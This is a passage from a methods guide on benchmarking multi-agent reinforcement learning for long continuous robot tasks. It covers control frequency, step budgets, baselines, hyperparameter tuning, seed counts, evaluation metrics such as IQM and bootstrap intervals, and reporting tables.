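A task run at a different control frequency is a different variant. Ten million decisions cover 139 hours of robot time at 20 Hz but only 28 hours at 100 Hz. Papers also need to specify whether a step means a decision or a physics step. CAMAR's simulation becomes unstable with time steps of 0.1 seconds, so Pshenitsyn and colleagues recommend 20 physics steps of 0.005 seconds for each decision. The same budget is then 20 times larger when counted in physics steps than in decisions.

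Reward shaping also changes the task, so every method should get the same shaping and fade schedule, and the final scores should leave the shaping out. In the Overcooked runs of the 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues, shaping rewards faded out over the first 5 million of 10 million steps, so the second half of training used only the sparse reward.

When a paper tests the reward shaping itself, repeating only the training is not enough. *GARDEN* (2026), which describes a system that designs rewards automatically, trained ten matched seeds with each reward but developed each reward only once. It notes that the seeds therefore don't show how much the results would vary if the search for a reward were repeated.

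### Choose the baselines

Besides the strongest published method, a long continuous task needs four baselines:

- A discretised version of the main method, to check whether fine control matters.
- A feed-forward version, to check whether memory matters.
- A single controller for the whole team, to measure the cost of acting separately.
- A classical planner, where one exists, to show how much of the task needs no learning.

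The planner's settings need care too. In CAMAR, for example, RRT ran for 50,000 iterations but RRT* ran for 3,000. A paper should also state any information the planner has that the agents lack, such as the full map.

### Set the budget

Researchers usually state training budgets in environment steps, but a team learns about a distant reward only by finishing episodes. Ten million steps make 62,500 episodes of 160 steps, the length of a CAMAR episode, but only 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

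Suppose an untrained team delivers the box by luck once in 10,000 episodes, and only deliveries earn a reward. The chance of never delivering it is 0.2% over 62,500 episodes, but 37% over the 10,000 episodes of the longer task. More than a third of training runs on that task would then fail because the team never received a reward. Papers should report the number of completed episodes as well as steps, especially where a dropped box ends the episode, because a team that always drops it after 50 steps gets 200,000 attempts from the same step budget.

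Gorsane and colleagues give on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience, ten times as many steps as off-policy methods, which reuse stored experience. They argue that on-policy methods need more experience to learn as much, and that the longer training usually takes little extra time on modern simulators. This rule explains CAMAR's unequal budgets, but ten to one may be too generous. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that QMIX took about four times as long as MAPPO for the same number of steps on both the foraging and warehouse tasks, so MAPPO would take about two and a half times as long as QMIX if it were given ten times the steps. Plotting every method against both steps and hours is safer. Steps matter more if experience will come from real robots, and hours matter more in a fast simulator.

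The hours add up quickly. Al Omari and colleagues trained IPPO on Craftax-Coop for 250 million steps in 52 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ million}}{250 \text{ million}} \times 52 \text{ minutes} = 208 \text{ minutes} \approx 3.5 \text{ hours per seed}.$$

Running ten seeds takes about 35 hours, and 40 full-length tuning runs take another 139, so one method needs about a week on a single processor. Comparing a main method with four learned competitors takes about five weeks. MAPPO would probably take longer than IPPO because its critic is larger.

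### Decide what to give up for speed

Most researchers could not use these budgets without simulators that run on graphics processors. Hinckeldey and colleagues report that Assistax simulates up to 412 times faster than comparable environments on ordinary processors, and trains 25 times faster. The training speedup is probably smaller because training also includes updating the networks. CAMAR runs more than 100,000 steps a second with fewer than 16 agents and about 1,400 with 800 agents.

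The speed comes partly from simpler physics. MJX, the version of MuJoCo that Assistax uses, slows down sharply as the number of possible collisions grows. Assistax therefore builds its robot from capsules and its furniture from boxes, leaves out cloth and other soft objects, and switches off some collisions. CAMAR simplifies further by making every object from circles.

When two robots press on a box, success depends on their contact with it. A policy may learn to exploit a grip that would slip in a more accurate simulator, and one learning method may be better at finding such grips than another. A designer can check this by training policies in the fast simulator and then testing them, without retraining, in a slower one with detailed shapes and all collisions switched on. Testing for 320 episodes of 1,000 steps takes only 320,000 steps. If the methods rank differently in the slower simulator,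 the original ranking depends on the simplified physics.

Running thousands of copies in parallel can also leave each update with data from only one part of a long episode. With 4,096 copies, a budget of 100 million steps gives each copy about 24 episodes of 1,000 steps. If all copies start together and the learner updates every 128 steps, the first update uses data only from robots approaching the box, and a later one uses data only from robots walking with it. Starting the copies at random points in the episode avoids this.

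### Tune every method equally

Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to tune all baselines with the same compute budget. *JaxAHT* (2026) comes close, with 140 random settings for nearly every method and task. It also publishes the spread of returns across those settings, which shows whether a method works well across many settings or only at one lucky one. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) allowed 40 trials per task but used existing settings from a software library where available. This saves compute but is fair only if the library's search was about as thorough.

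Using the same hyperparameters for every method is unfair because it can handicap some of them. In their 2025 experiments on MABrax, Tessera and colleagues found that the best learning rate on Ant was 0.003 for recurrent policies and 0.0003 for feed-forward ones. On Half-Cheetah, recurrent policies did best with the lower rate, 0.00021, compared with 0.001 for feed-forward ones.

Tuning with short runs takes less compute but favours methods that learn quickly at first. A reasonable compromise is to try 40 settings at a tenth of the full budget and then run the best five at full length. At the Craftax-Coop speed, this takes about 31 hours per method, compared with 139 hours to run all 40 at full length.

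On a long task, the search should include three settings that researchers often leave fixed:

- The discount factor. The 2026 audit used 0.99 for every suite, which is too low for a reward 1,000 steps away. Since changing it changes what the learner maximises, the comparison should use undiscounted return or success rate.
- PPO's blending parameter $\lambda$. At the audit's values of $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a typical update looks about 17 steps ahead.
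- Memory length during training. A recurrent PPO policy usually learns from segments of experience, which were 128 to 300 steps long in the audit.

Segment length is easy to overlook. Learning can't directly connect an observation to a decision in a later segment, even if the network carries its memory across the boundary. At 20 Hz, a 128-step segment lasts 6.4 seconds, so a robot that saw a ramp ten seconds ago gets no direct training signal to remember it. *Oryx* describes an earlier method, Sable, that also trains on fixed-length chunks but passes its memory from one chunk to the next. This keeps the memory consistent, but the chunk length still has to appear in the paper. If a recurrent policy does no better than a feed-forward one, a longer segment is worth trying before concluding that the task doesn't need memory.

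### Choose the seeds

In the one-sided signed-rank test described earlier, the number of paired seeds limits how small the p-value can get. The third column gives the chance of a significant result when the better method wins 80% of pairs on average.

| Paired seeds | Smallest possible p-value | Chance of p below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.001 | roughly 75% |

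Three seeds can't reach 0.05 however large the difference is. Five can, but only if the better method wins all five pairs, which has a probability of $0.8^5$. (The figure for ten seeds assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve.)

More evaluation episodes can't make up for too few seeds. Let $R$ be the number of training runs and $E$ the number of test episodes for each. The standard error of the average score is

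$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{R\,E}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread between episodes of one trained team. Suppose success rates vary by 0.2 between runs and average about 50%, so that $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is about 0.5. Three runs with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 0.12. Ten runs with 32 episodes each give 0.07, with about a ninth as many test episodes.

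*TANDEM* (2026) trained only one policy per method and tested each on the same 100 unseen worlds. The paper acknowledges that its test compares these particular policies, so the results can't show that the better method would win again after retraining. However, its use of separate sets of worlds for training, plotting progress and final scores is worth copying, as is its practice of training every method on the same worlds in the same order.

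Pairing can make each seed more informative. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, cover paired comparisons among many other practices, and Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out when they help. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two methods' scores on the same seed, and both vary by about the same amount, $r$ paired runs are as precise as

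$$r_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, 20 paired runs are worth 40. Sharma tested this in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds. The estimated effect on wealth inequality had a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

Two learning algorithms probably have less in common than two versions of one economy. IPPO and MAPPO soon visit different states even from the same seed, so the correlation between their results may be close to zero, in which case pairing their runs by seed doesn't help. With five seeds and no correlation, a paired confidence interval based on the t-distribution is about 20% wider than an unpaired one. Researchers should publish the correlation along with the paired result.

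### Evaluate

On tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 2022 schedule of 32 evaluation episodes after every 10,000 training steps uses 3.2 evaluation steps for each training step. Evaluating every 5% of training, as the 2026 audit did, takes 640,000 steps in total, or 0.6% of a 100-million-step run.

Researchers then have to choose which point in training to score. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the absolute metric, which takes the best policy found during training and tests it again on ten times as many episodes. The new test matters because luck is likely to inflate the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a team's true success rate is 50% at all 20 checkpoints. If each checkpoint is tested on 32 episodes, the best score will average about 66%. A fresh test on 320 episodes would give about 50%, give or take 3 points.

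The absolute metric still doesn't show when a policy gets worse late in training, so papers should also report the score at the end, and they should never compare one kind of score with the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) re-evaluated DER, an Atari method, with the more generous scoring rule used for a rival method, CURL. DER then scored far above CURL's published result, although CURL had appeared to be better.

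The number of test episodes needed depends on the task. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to choose it that takes little compute. The researchers tested some agents at every checkpoint on 100 fixed starting conditions, then checked how many of those conditions were enough to distinguish typical improvements from noise. Fifty were enough in that environment. A long task that ends in either delivery or failure may need more.

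### Aggregate

Scores from different tasks need a common scale before they can be averaged. Gorsane and colleagues set the lowest score of any compared method on a task to 0 and the highest to 1. This scale exaggerates noise when every method fails. If all returns lie between 2 and 3 out of a possible 1,000, it spreads them from 0 to 1. The scale can also change when a paper adds a method. Fixed reference points are better, such as 0 for the return of a motionless team and 1 for the return of a planner or the highest possible return.

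The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose methods A and B each have two runs on four tasks, the last of which is long:

| | Three short tasks | Long task | Mean | IQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0.775 |
| Method B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.775 |

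For both methods, the IQM is the average of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues prefer it to the mean because one outlier at the top couldn't change it, and to the median because it varies less from one set of runs to another. But the IQM also drops the lowest quarter of the scores, which here come from the long task, the only one where A and B differ. The long tasks in a suite should therefore have their own summary. That summary should include the share of successful runs as well as the IQM, because a method that solves the task in two runs out of eight has an IQM of 0.

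A performance profile avoids this problem by showing all the scores. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the fraction of runs that score higher. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each, that is

$$\text{profile}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs that score above } \tau}{M N}.$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, method A's profile is at 75% and method B's at 100%. At $\tau = 0.75$ both are at 62.5%.

A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the IQM might change with new training runs. The bootstrap draws $N$ runs at random from each task, allowing repeats, and computes the IQM of that sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A comparison of two methods should use an interval for the difference between their IQMs, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

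Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow with three runs per task but reliable with about ten. Their test used 26 Atari games, so a suite with three or four long tasks may need more runs. The bootstrap is most misleading when all runs have the same result. If three runs all fail, every resample contains only failures, and the interval for the success rate is 0 to 0. Yet a method that succeeds in 60% of runs would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time.

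Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests, because people read a result just short of the threshold as no effect. An interval for the difference is more informative, and the signed-rank test is best used as a supplement to it.

### Report

Gorsane and colleagues ask for all hyperparameters, implementation details, computing requirements, code and raw scores. A long continuous task needs some further entries, shown here with invented values for the two-robot carry:

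| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions per second, physics steps per decision | 20, 10 |
| Step limit, median steps reached | 600, 410 |
| Reward and shaping | 1 on arrival; closeness bonus that fades out by 50 million steps |
| Discount, $\lambda$, training segment | 0.998, 0.95, 256 steps |
| Parallel copies, completed episodes per run | 2,048, about 240,000 |
| Contact model | boxes and capsules, no collisions between a robot's own links |
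| Tuning | 40 short and 5 full runs for every method |
| Time per run | 3.5 hours on one named processor |

The raw scores should include every run, even the failed ones, so that other researchers can recompute any summary. Samvelyan and colleagues published the results of all their runs, and without those results Gorsane and colleagues could not have shown that the SMAC ranking depended on the choice of maps.
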